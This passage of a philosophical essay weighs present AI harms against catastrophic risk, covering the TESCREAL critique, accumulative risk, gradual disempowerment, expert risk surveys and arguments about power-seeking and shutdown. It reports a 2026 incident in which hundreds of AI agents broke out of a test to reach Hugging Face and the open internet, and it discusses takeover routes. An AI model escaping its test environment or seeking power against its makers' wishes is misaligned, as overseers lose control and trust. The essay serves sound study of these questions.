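Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest attack. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of these movements broadly share the hope that technology will let humanity transcend its present limits, often by creating superior minds and spreading through space.

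According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the values that drive companies to build human-level AI come from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of that movement remain widespread among people trying to build such AI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. Torres adds that those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate its development have nearly the same vision of the future.

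Defenders answer that the acronym groups together people who disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Some want to halt AI research, and others want no limits on it. Most of the public presumably fears an AI catastrophe without wanting to settle space or redesign the human body. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true, so what the intellectual forebears of a system's makers believed about heredity has no bearing on whether that system might kill everyone.

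The criticism is stronger as an explanation of why companies are building the technology at all. Loi and colleagues complain that optimists and pessimists both treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the debate shifts from whether anyone should build it to how to align it. That describes many executives well, but the signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition deny that superintelligence is inevitable.

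MacAskill defends longtermism by arguing that abolitionists and feminists also worked for people who would live after them. Jecker and colleagues reply that those movements fought injustices of their own time, and that people are not wronged if AI prevents them from existing. Their first point seems too strong, since it would also count against someone who cuts carbon emissions for the sake of the next century. Loi and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting that future people matter and rejecting only the calculations that let their interests overwhelm everyone else's.

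### Are certainty and identifiability moral reasons?

A certain harm does not come before an uncertain one just because it is certain. Airlines lose luggage every day and crash very rarely, but nobody thinks they should put preventing lost luggage ahead of preventing crashes. Wrongful arrest, one of the present harms, is far worse than a lost suitcase, but the example is only about certainty. Expected value already takes account of certainty, so giving present harms further priority for being certain would count it twice.

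Caution about how the world might turn out favours work on catastrophe, so it is a poor defence of the double counting. Cautious people buy insurance, accepting a small certain loss to avoid a large unlikely one. Caution favours present harms only for people who want to be sure that they personally made a difference. That wish is understandable, but it concerns the helper more than the victims. A better practical reason to prefer present harms is that people often know how to fix them. For example, a tax office can immediately delete an indicator for nationality.

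Identifiability raises a similar problem. Suppose a mining company spends €10 million to rescue one trapped miner but refuses to spend €1 million on ventilation that would prevent one death a year. The miner who dies next year will also have a name and a family. People feel differently about the two cases, probably in large part for psychological reasons, and charities rely on the same effect when they put one child's face on a poster.

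There may still be a moral difference, which a contractualist can explain. The trapped miner faces almost certain death, while each of a thousand colleagues faces a one-in-a-thousand risk, so his complaint is stronger than any one of theirs. By this reasoning, a family that officials have already ruined has a far stronger complaint than someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. But the family's advantage shrinks as the risk grows. If the chance of death were 10%, each of 8 billion people would have a very serious complaint.

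Identifiability also justifies less than its defenders want. It is a reason to compensate the 26,000 Dutch parents, but not to prefer a law against future discrimination to one against future catastrophe, because nobody knows whom either law would protect.

Accountability and disadvantage are better reasons for putting present harms first, because neither depends on how vividly anyone pictures the victims. A state that has wronged its citizens owes them a remedy in a way that it doesn't owe one to accident victims, and many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off.

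### If the catastrophe is likely and near

Suppose now that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. The possible victims would be people alive today, including everyone AI already harms. A handful of companies that we can already name would be responsible, although no court would be left to hold them to account. Disadvantaged people would bear the risk along with everyone else, without the money or influence to do much about it. Of the four reasons for putting present harms first, only their certainty still clearly separates them from the catastrophe, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is too high for that difference to justify giving them much priority.

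Several critics more or less accept this, and put present harms first largely because they think the catastrophe is remote. Richards and colleagues say that governments and researchers have limited time and money, and compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but too unlikely to be a top priority. They also name "checkpoints" that would change their minds. One is machines running the whole supply chain, because they think AI would have no reason to kill us while it still depends on people for power stations, chips and mines. Another is AI having autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction.

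Richards and colleagues deserve credit for saying what would change their minds. But a checkpoint helps only if someone has the authority to stop there, and companies will have a commercial reason to automate each further step. AI's dependence on people also doesn't protect against someone using it to make a virus. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that misuse could cause massive death, and argue only that this wouldn't require superintelligence.

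Price and Connelly think it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once. Whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from present harms is a factual question, but some duties don't compete for attention. For example, a tax office can meet its duty not to discriminate by no longer scoring parents by nationality, however likely a catastrophe is. Present harms and catastrophic risk do compete for money, staff and parliamentary time. A legislature with time for only one AI bill would have to choose, and if it believed there was a 10% risk of catastrophe within a decade, it could hardly justify leaving that risk until later.

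## The view that present harms can add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could grow into an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller, familiar disruptions, including deepfakes, data theft, surveillance and lost jobs, weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. If present harms can lead to catastrophe in this way, a legislature would find it easier to choose between a bill on present harms and a bill on catastrophe.

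Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of present harms from AI to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect can be irreversible. She thinks most writers on existential risk have neglected this route to catastrophe. Ord excludes it by definition, because he uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event.

### The perfect storm

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants adjust their persuasion to each person's reactions, and people who have been manipulated once are easier to manipulate again. Forged messages from friends and relatives are so convincing that people can no longer check a doubtful story by asking someone they trust.

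Security gets worse at the same time. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to link the devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments expand surveillance, and people who think someone may be watching stop voicing dissent.

The economy also becomes fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and finance. Automated traders react to one another so fast that a small disturbance can become a crash.

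Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and the weakened markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors used to be minor, begin to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with trusted institutions and a sound economy might have survived the same attack.

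Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration and does not estimate how likely it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in her account and similar ones, every reaction makes the danger worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although their resistance only provokes more of it. A country that lost 40% of its jobs would surely get a government that promised to address the losses, though that government might not govern well.

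Jedlička does not find this reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. In the same way, customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires no shock or collapse. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

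Companies pay people because they need workers, and people's spending helps determine what companies produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and that influence. Companies also hand over decisions about investment and management to AI, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how human values could erode in the process. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects those values less well than the work of people alone, but still win because they are more efficient.

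Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on, so an ideology that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to die out with them. Once AI does the work and produces most of the stories, songs and arguments, harmful ideas no longer have that disadvantage.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) points out that a gradual shift in what people want need not feel like a loss to them, because they judge their culture by preferences it gave them. Elections and consumer boycotts would then be poor safeguards. This is a problem for anyone who relies on public consent, but the argument needs a test of harm that doesn't depend on people's own preferences. Otherwise it could treat every contented person as a victim. Preferences have always changed between generations, and that alone does not make people powerless.

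States need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and uses AI to do its work has less reason to do so. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would draft, interpret and apply them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. The paper wrongly says that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty; Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens. But both give their citizens little say in government, so the comparison is still a useful warning about political power. Norway, which was a democracy before it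 found oil, suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, questions whether everyone would lose power. People would still own the machines and receive the income from them, and their spending would still shape culture. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, these people would get plenty of warning before they lost control, and they would have every reason to prevent it. The essay concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario involve either misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few humans. Its rough guess is that either of these is ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone.

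Defenders of the scenario reply that competition could force even powerful people to give up control. Suppose two companies ask their AI systems to make them as powerful as possible, but one insists that its human managers stay in charge. If that slows the company down, the other wins. Sceptics answer that a well-aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide what to do with the gains. The disagreement is largely about whether keeping AI under human control slows a group down permanently. If it does, careful groups will keep losing ground, but if making the system safe takes only a month's delay, they may fall slightly behind and then keep pace.

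### Whether each contributor wrongs anyone

If a few owners end up with all the power, it is fairly clear whom to blame, but responsibility is harder to assign when thousands of companies, officials and customers each contribute a little and none intends the result.

Many contributors to Kasirzadeh's perfect storm wrong somebody, whether or not society later collapses. A fraudster who clones a voice wrongs the person he robs, and a government that spies on its critics wrongs them. By contrast, the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues includes contributors who do nothing wrong by ordinary standards, such as a shop owner who replaces a cashier, a listener who enjoys machine-made songs and a minister who takes good advice from an AI.

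Even a small contribution can matter when judged by its expected value, though the shop owner could say that her choice makes no difference. Suppose that 10,000 companies are deciding whether to hand their main decisions to AI. There is a 1% chance that society will collapse if enough of them do it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. Each company then has a 0.01 × 1/10,000 = one-in-a-million chance of making the difference between collapse and no collapse. If the collapse would kill everyone, each company's decision has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, the same as the one-in-a-million model release in Häggström's example.

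These numbers are invented, and the calculation fails if the outcome is already settled. If 3,000 companies are enough to cause the collapse and 9,000 will go ahead regardless, one company's restraint saves nobody.

Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No single press makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Contractualists can reach a similar conclusion because someone could reasonably reject a principle that lets every company automate whenever it is profitable, even if one company acting on it alone would harm nobody.

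The shop owner still has a better defence than the torturers, who know they are causing agony and do no good by it. She offers cheaper food and cannot foresee a collapse. If she kept the cashier while her competitors automated, she might go out of business. A duty to support rules that bind every shop therefore seems more plausible than a duty to resist automation alone.

Some contributors also contribute more than others. A frontier company that supplies the same model to all 10,000 businesses contributes to each of their decisions, and it probably knows more about the risks than they do. But it can't solve the whole problem by making the model safer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

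### Proposals for common ground

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest treating both kinds of danger as ordinary risk management. They sort risks by likelihood and impact, and tentatively place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, while discrimination is almost certain but has a lower overall impact. They compare this to a chemical company, where competent managers would both prevent spills now and prepare for the day when the business model no longer works, in proportion to the risks.

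The advice is sensible, but the two sides disagree about where runaway AI belongs on the chart. The chart also places each risk separately, so it cannot show how one risk contributes to another, although Sætra and Danaher do urge managers to consider risks as a whole. They acknowledge that critics who see talk of extinction as the product of a sinister ideology are unlikely to fill in the chart with the other side.

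For those critics, Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance in a proposal by the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that the two sides agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Stix and Maas borrow the idea from constitutional law, where it is called an "incompletely theorized agreement". Countries with very different moral and religious traditions accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has settled what they are for. They can also produce vague principles, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, that don't require anyone to do anything.

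Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, think the two sides of the dispute have common ground, because present harms and catastrophic risks share some causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Less money had gone to Black patients, so it underestimated their needs. The other causes are competition and weak accountability, which encourage companies to release systems before testing them properly.

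*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) also finds these shared concerns, but identifies the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main disagreements. Knowing that the problems have common causes doesn't settle how much money each should get.

At least two policies would serve both concerns:

- **Independent audits:** Outside inspectors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they could also test whether a model can copy itself or evade human control. An audit of the Dutch tax model could have caught its use of nationality.
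- **Human oversight of critical decisions:** A requirement that a person approve a demand for benefit repayments or a military strike could protect people now and slow the loss of human control. It works only if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

The two concerns conflict over who should control the most powerful models. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need centralised control, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many separate bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find. She proposes combining the two approaches, which seems workable for monitoring. But if governments let only a few closely supervised companies build the most powerful AI, they also concentrate wealth and influence in those companies, which is one of the things that weakens society in her scenario. Letting anyone download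 and modify the models would spread that power, but it would also help terrorists and make a dangerous model impossible to recall.

### Whether a slow decline is existential

People can support audits and human oversight without believing that present harms threaten humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh claims that these harms do threaten it, and considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. In the Covid pandemic, for example, an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

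Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic's initial shock within a couple of years. Survivors of the perfect storm would still have farmland and books, and could rebuild over centuries unless the wars at the end of the scenario were too devastating. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her view, that accumulated harms could be catastrophic but not necessarily permanent, which is much easier to defend. The difference between the two versions matters far more on the impersonal view than on a person-affecting one.

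Kulveit and colleagues face a different version of the objection, which is that most people in history had little influence over their rulers, and few would call that an existential catastrophe. The reply is that those rulers still needed their subjects, who could strike or revolt, whereas AI might remove this power for good. Sienicki and Sienicki require permanence, so a corrupt government or a bad decade for democracy would not count either, though officials might keep their formal authority and still be permanently powerless. Deciding whether people have lost their influence requires moral judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

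### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh's account depends on harms crossing a critical threshold, but she leaves the task of setting that threshold to other work. She suggests researchers could do so by assessing likelihood and impact, studying past trends and consulting experts, and then update it over time. Until someone does this, advocates can present almost any social problem as a step towards the end of civilisation. It is also hard to say what would count against the theory, since a calm decade might mean either that society is resilient or that it is becoming more fragile.

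She answers the related complaint that the model is too complex to be useful by saying that its complexity reflects how the world works. She wants researchers to build simulations and monitor for early signs of instability. That is a reasonable research programme, but it is not yet evidence that the danger is large.

The essay on the Alignment Forum concludes instead that, because gradual disempowerment is slow, people could watch it unfold and deal with it when they understand it better. They need to prepare in advance for a sudden takeover because it might leave no time to respond. Waiting makes sense if people keep the power to change course, but the case for an early tax on AI rests on the fear that governments will stop wanting to help their citizens before the problem becomes obvious.

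Requiring regulators to know the exact point of collapse before they act would be too strict. Bank regulators set minimum capital requirements without knowing exactly how little capital would cause a crisis, and AI regulators could similarly set limits well short of disaster. But bank regulators can learn from many past crises, while AI regulators have no past societal collapse caused by AI to study.

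## How much evidence of danger creates a duty to act

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so estimates of its likelihood rely on arguments, minor incidents and expert opinion. Some people think this evidence is enough to create a duty to act. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority without giving a probability, and many of its signatories presumably think that a credible chance of extinction creates duties by itself. Others hold that a probability nobody can measure creates no duties, or at least none strong enough to justify halting a useful technology.

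### What AI researchers estimate

The best-documented survey is by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Everyone got a general question about very bad outcomes, and nearly everyone also got one of three questions about extinction:

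| Question, shortened | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| If machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, will the long-run effect be extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
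| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Newspapers often report these as estimates of extinction, but three of the questions also include permanent disempowerment, and the other covers any extremely bad outcome. The answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet the median estimate for it is twice as high. This inconsistency is less serious than it looks because most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share who say 10% or more passes one half.

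A more common complaint is that only 15% of the people contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. In defence of the survey, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

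That is good evidence that alarmed researchers did not produce the result. It doesn't fully address the objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions already assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. If a question suggests extinction, it could have the most influence on people who had never considered it.

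The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel questioned in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow progress, the median was 2%. The experts also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

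Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, have been less worried about extinction than AI experts have. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts. But superforecasters on the 2026 panel thought the smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did.

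Researchers may also have become more cautious about the speed of AI development. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

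Estimates from prominent individuals vary much more than these medians suggest. Grey and Segerie list estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 80% from Dan Hendrycks, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

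Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the extinction question to people at a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer was about 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. Nine in ten of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from largely the same human writing and their estimates are therefore not independent.

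### What such a number can mean

An insurer can estimate that a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year because about one in a hundred similar houses burns down each year, but there is no such frequency for human extinction. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls the percentages given for extinction "absolutely unscientific" in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*.

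The case for his view is quite strong. A weather forecaster who says 10% on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can ever check a forecast of extinction this way. The numbers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million, which would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found such an effect, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't.

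The usual defence is that the number expresses a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% is as confident that AI will cause extinction as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. Such a belief can be well or badly founded even if nobody can measure a frequency. One way to examine it is to split the argument into steps. Suppose extinction requires six things to happen, and someone gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 60% each, it is about 5%. Reasonable people who differ modestly about each step can therefore reach very different estimates, and someone who thinks one step almost impossible will reach an estimate near zero.

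Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because he probably means that the evidence doesn't rule out 10%. That is a much weaker claim than saying the evidence supports 10% over 1%.

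AI Impacts argues that governments cannot avoid guessing how large the danger is, since letting companies continue is a bet that it is small and stopping them is a bet that it is large. It therefore seems better to state the guess openly. But AI Impacts also says that its results are rough, and are often better treated as a reason for urgent further study than as numbers to act on.

### The gap in the argument about power

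In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the sceptics' most careful argument, which addresses the reasons for expecting catastrophe rather than numerical estimates of its likelihood. He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, but denies that this makes the system likely to seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even most people who would rob a bank don't want to rule the world. An argument for existential catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

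One such argument starts from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Thorstad agrees that some error is likely, but argues that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about green tea. The well-known examples of serious error mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing program that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, and language models understand much more. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

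Another argument comes from a 2021 paper in which Alexander Turner and colleagues prove mathematically that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. Shutdown has the highest value in only two of them, so the machine does better by staying on in the other four.

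Thorstad objects that counting possible goals is weak evidence of which goals a trained system will have. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He adds that the theorem would give a different result if shutdown led to a large network of harmless states, in which the machine could, for example, count sheep forever. For most goals, shutting down would then be the better choice. If adding such states would make a real system accept shutdown, the danger is easy to fix, and if it wouldn't, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

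This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of danger. The reply about language models is weaker, because a system that can explain why an act is wrong may do it anyway. Thorstad also shows only that certain arguments fall short, not that the danger is small. He concludes that the present level of political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. That is a view about the burden of proof, and people who want precaution reject it.

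The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. A business would not normally trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in minor ones, so people would have many chances to notice bad behaviour. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may build powerful AI, because restrictions concentrate power and could leave everyone more exposed if they failed.

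### The claim of no evidence, and the events of 2026

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that claims of existential risk from AI have no empirical support. As of November 2025, he found no AI system that kept improving itself without human direction, had strategic awareness, or was misaligned in a way that was both lethal and impossible to correct, and he found that humans had designed every major advance. He adds that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is near.

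Some of his evidence was weak even then. He argues that returns are diminishing because yearly gains on a general-knowledge test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But the best models were already close to 100% on that test, so they had little room to improve.

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described gaps in the testing procedures and how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700 and says they did it to solve a problem. Other companies disclosed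 similar incidents soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

It is now hard to claim that nobody has seen AI systems act strategically against their makers' wishes. The incident also weakens Thorstad's reply about language models, since a model that can recite the reasons against a crime evidently might still commit it. And it exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a cautious customer could not have stopped agents that were still inside the developer's own test. But the agents misbehaved in pursuit of a narrow task, which Thorstad distinguishes from trying to rule the world.

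The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* says that AI companies already report signs of models helping to build better successors. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September 2026 essay that internal results had made him more confident that the present pace could extend into recursive self-improvement. El Louadi's claim that humans control every important step is therefore becoming less true. But he asked for sustained improvement without human direction, and a model that helps its makers build the next one does not yet meet that standard.

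His third claim still holds, because no misaligned AI has caused a lethal disaster that people could not correct. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* cites a contributor to MIT Technology Review who argues that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone with its present abilities. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gives a high estimate of the risk over the next decade but considers the risk from today's models low.

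El Louadi is right that a lack of warning signs should lower people's estimates, but the same reasoning requires them to raise their estimates when a sign appears. Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance to the theory that advanced AI will become uncontrollable. They think a serious escape by the end of 2026 is 60% likely if the theory is true and 20% likely if it is false. Without an escape, their confidence in the theory should fall:

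0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5%

With one, it should rise:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

These numbers are invented, and a sceptic who expected careless testing to produce such an escape anyway would hardly change their mind. But someone who counted the years without such an incident as evidence of safety can't dismiss this one as irrelevant.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already manage risk this way. An emergency room examines many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse. Price therefore denies that the two sides need equally good evidence.

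The reasoning can be made exact. Suppose that a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of some disaster. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill use for bed nets, the same money would save 2.5 million lives from malaria. The programme does better if

probability of disaster × 0.1 × number of deaths > 2.5 million

- If the disaster would kill 80 million people, its probability has to be above 31%.
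- If it would kill 800 million, the probability has to be above 3%.
- If it would kill all 8 billion people, the probability has to be above 0.3%.

In the last case, the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would be barely high enough to justify the programme, and the researchers' 5% would justify it easily. So people who disagree about the probability by a factor of ten may still agree on what to do.

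However, the probability of extinction needed to justify the programme depends equally on how much of the risk it removes. If it removed only a thousandth, the probability would again have to be above 31%. Critics of spending on AI safety might therefore do better to dispute that the spending helps than that the danger is real. Cheaper measures are easier to justify, and a $10 million investigation that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.03%.

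Price's own threshold is much lower. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Hardly anyone on either side could show that AI meets this standard. The standard is therefore a good reason to take the danger seriously, which is Price's main concern, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to give up.

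Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, but expert judgement can be informative without such a measurement. NASA had no large trials of the space shuttle either. Its managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Shuttles were eventually lost on two of 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate than the managers' figure. But the engineers were judging a machine they had built and flown, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

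The rule also faces the Pascalian objection to acting on tiny probabilities. Price replies that experts put the danger from AI far higher than that. He reports their views accurately, but his argument then depends on estimates that sceptics reject. His rule sets a much lower threshold for action, but we still need some reason to think that the risk exceeds it.

### Precaution against AI and against delay

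The precautionary principle can justify action even when the probability of harm is unknown. In its weak form, it holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Few people disagree with this, partly because it requires so little. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but doesn't determine which measures to take or how much they may cost.

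The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof, so that nobody may begin a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. The pause letter of 2023 and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence both come close to this rule. The rule has clear consequences, but nobody can prove that a new technology is harmless, and a society that had always applied it strictly would probably have no vaccines or aircraft.

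The best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it forbids every option. Banning a technology is also dangerous, and nobody can prove that the ban is safe. The objection applies to AI if Bostrom is right that people would die during a delay whom superintelligence could have cured. Anyone who demands that developers prove their systems safe would also have to demand that supporters of a pause prove the pause safe.

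One reply is that a government can end a mistaken pause, but nobody can undo extinction. This is a strong reason to treat the two errors differently, although it doesn't help patients who die during the pause. Another reply is that the cures are as speculative as the catastrophe. Nobody has measured the probability that superintelligence would stop ageing, so a sceptic who dismisses estimates of extinction as unscientific can't cite such benefits as a reason to hurry.

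The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a narrower principle, which draws on John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. The second is much less clear, because the old and the sick stand to gain much more from a cure developed with AI than the young and healthy do. The principle therefore supports caution most clearly where the benefits of speed are small, as when a company wants to release a model a few months before its rival.

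### Whether the dispute is about facts or values

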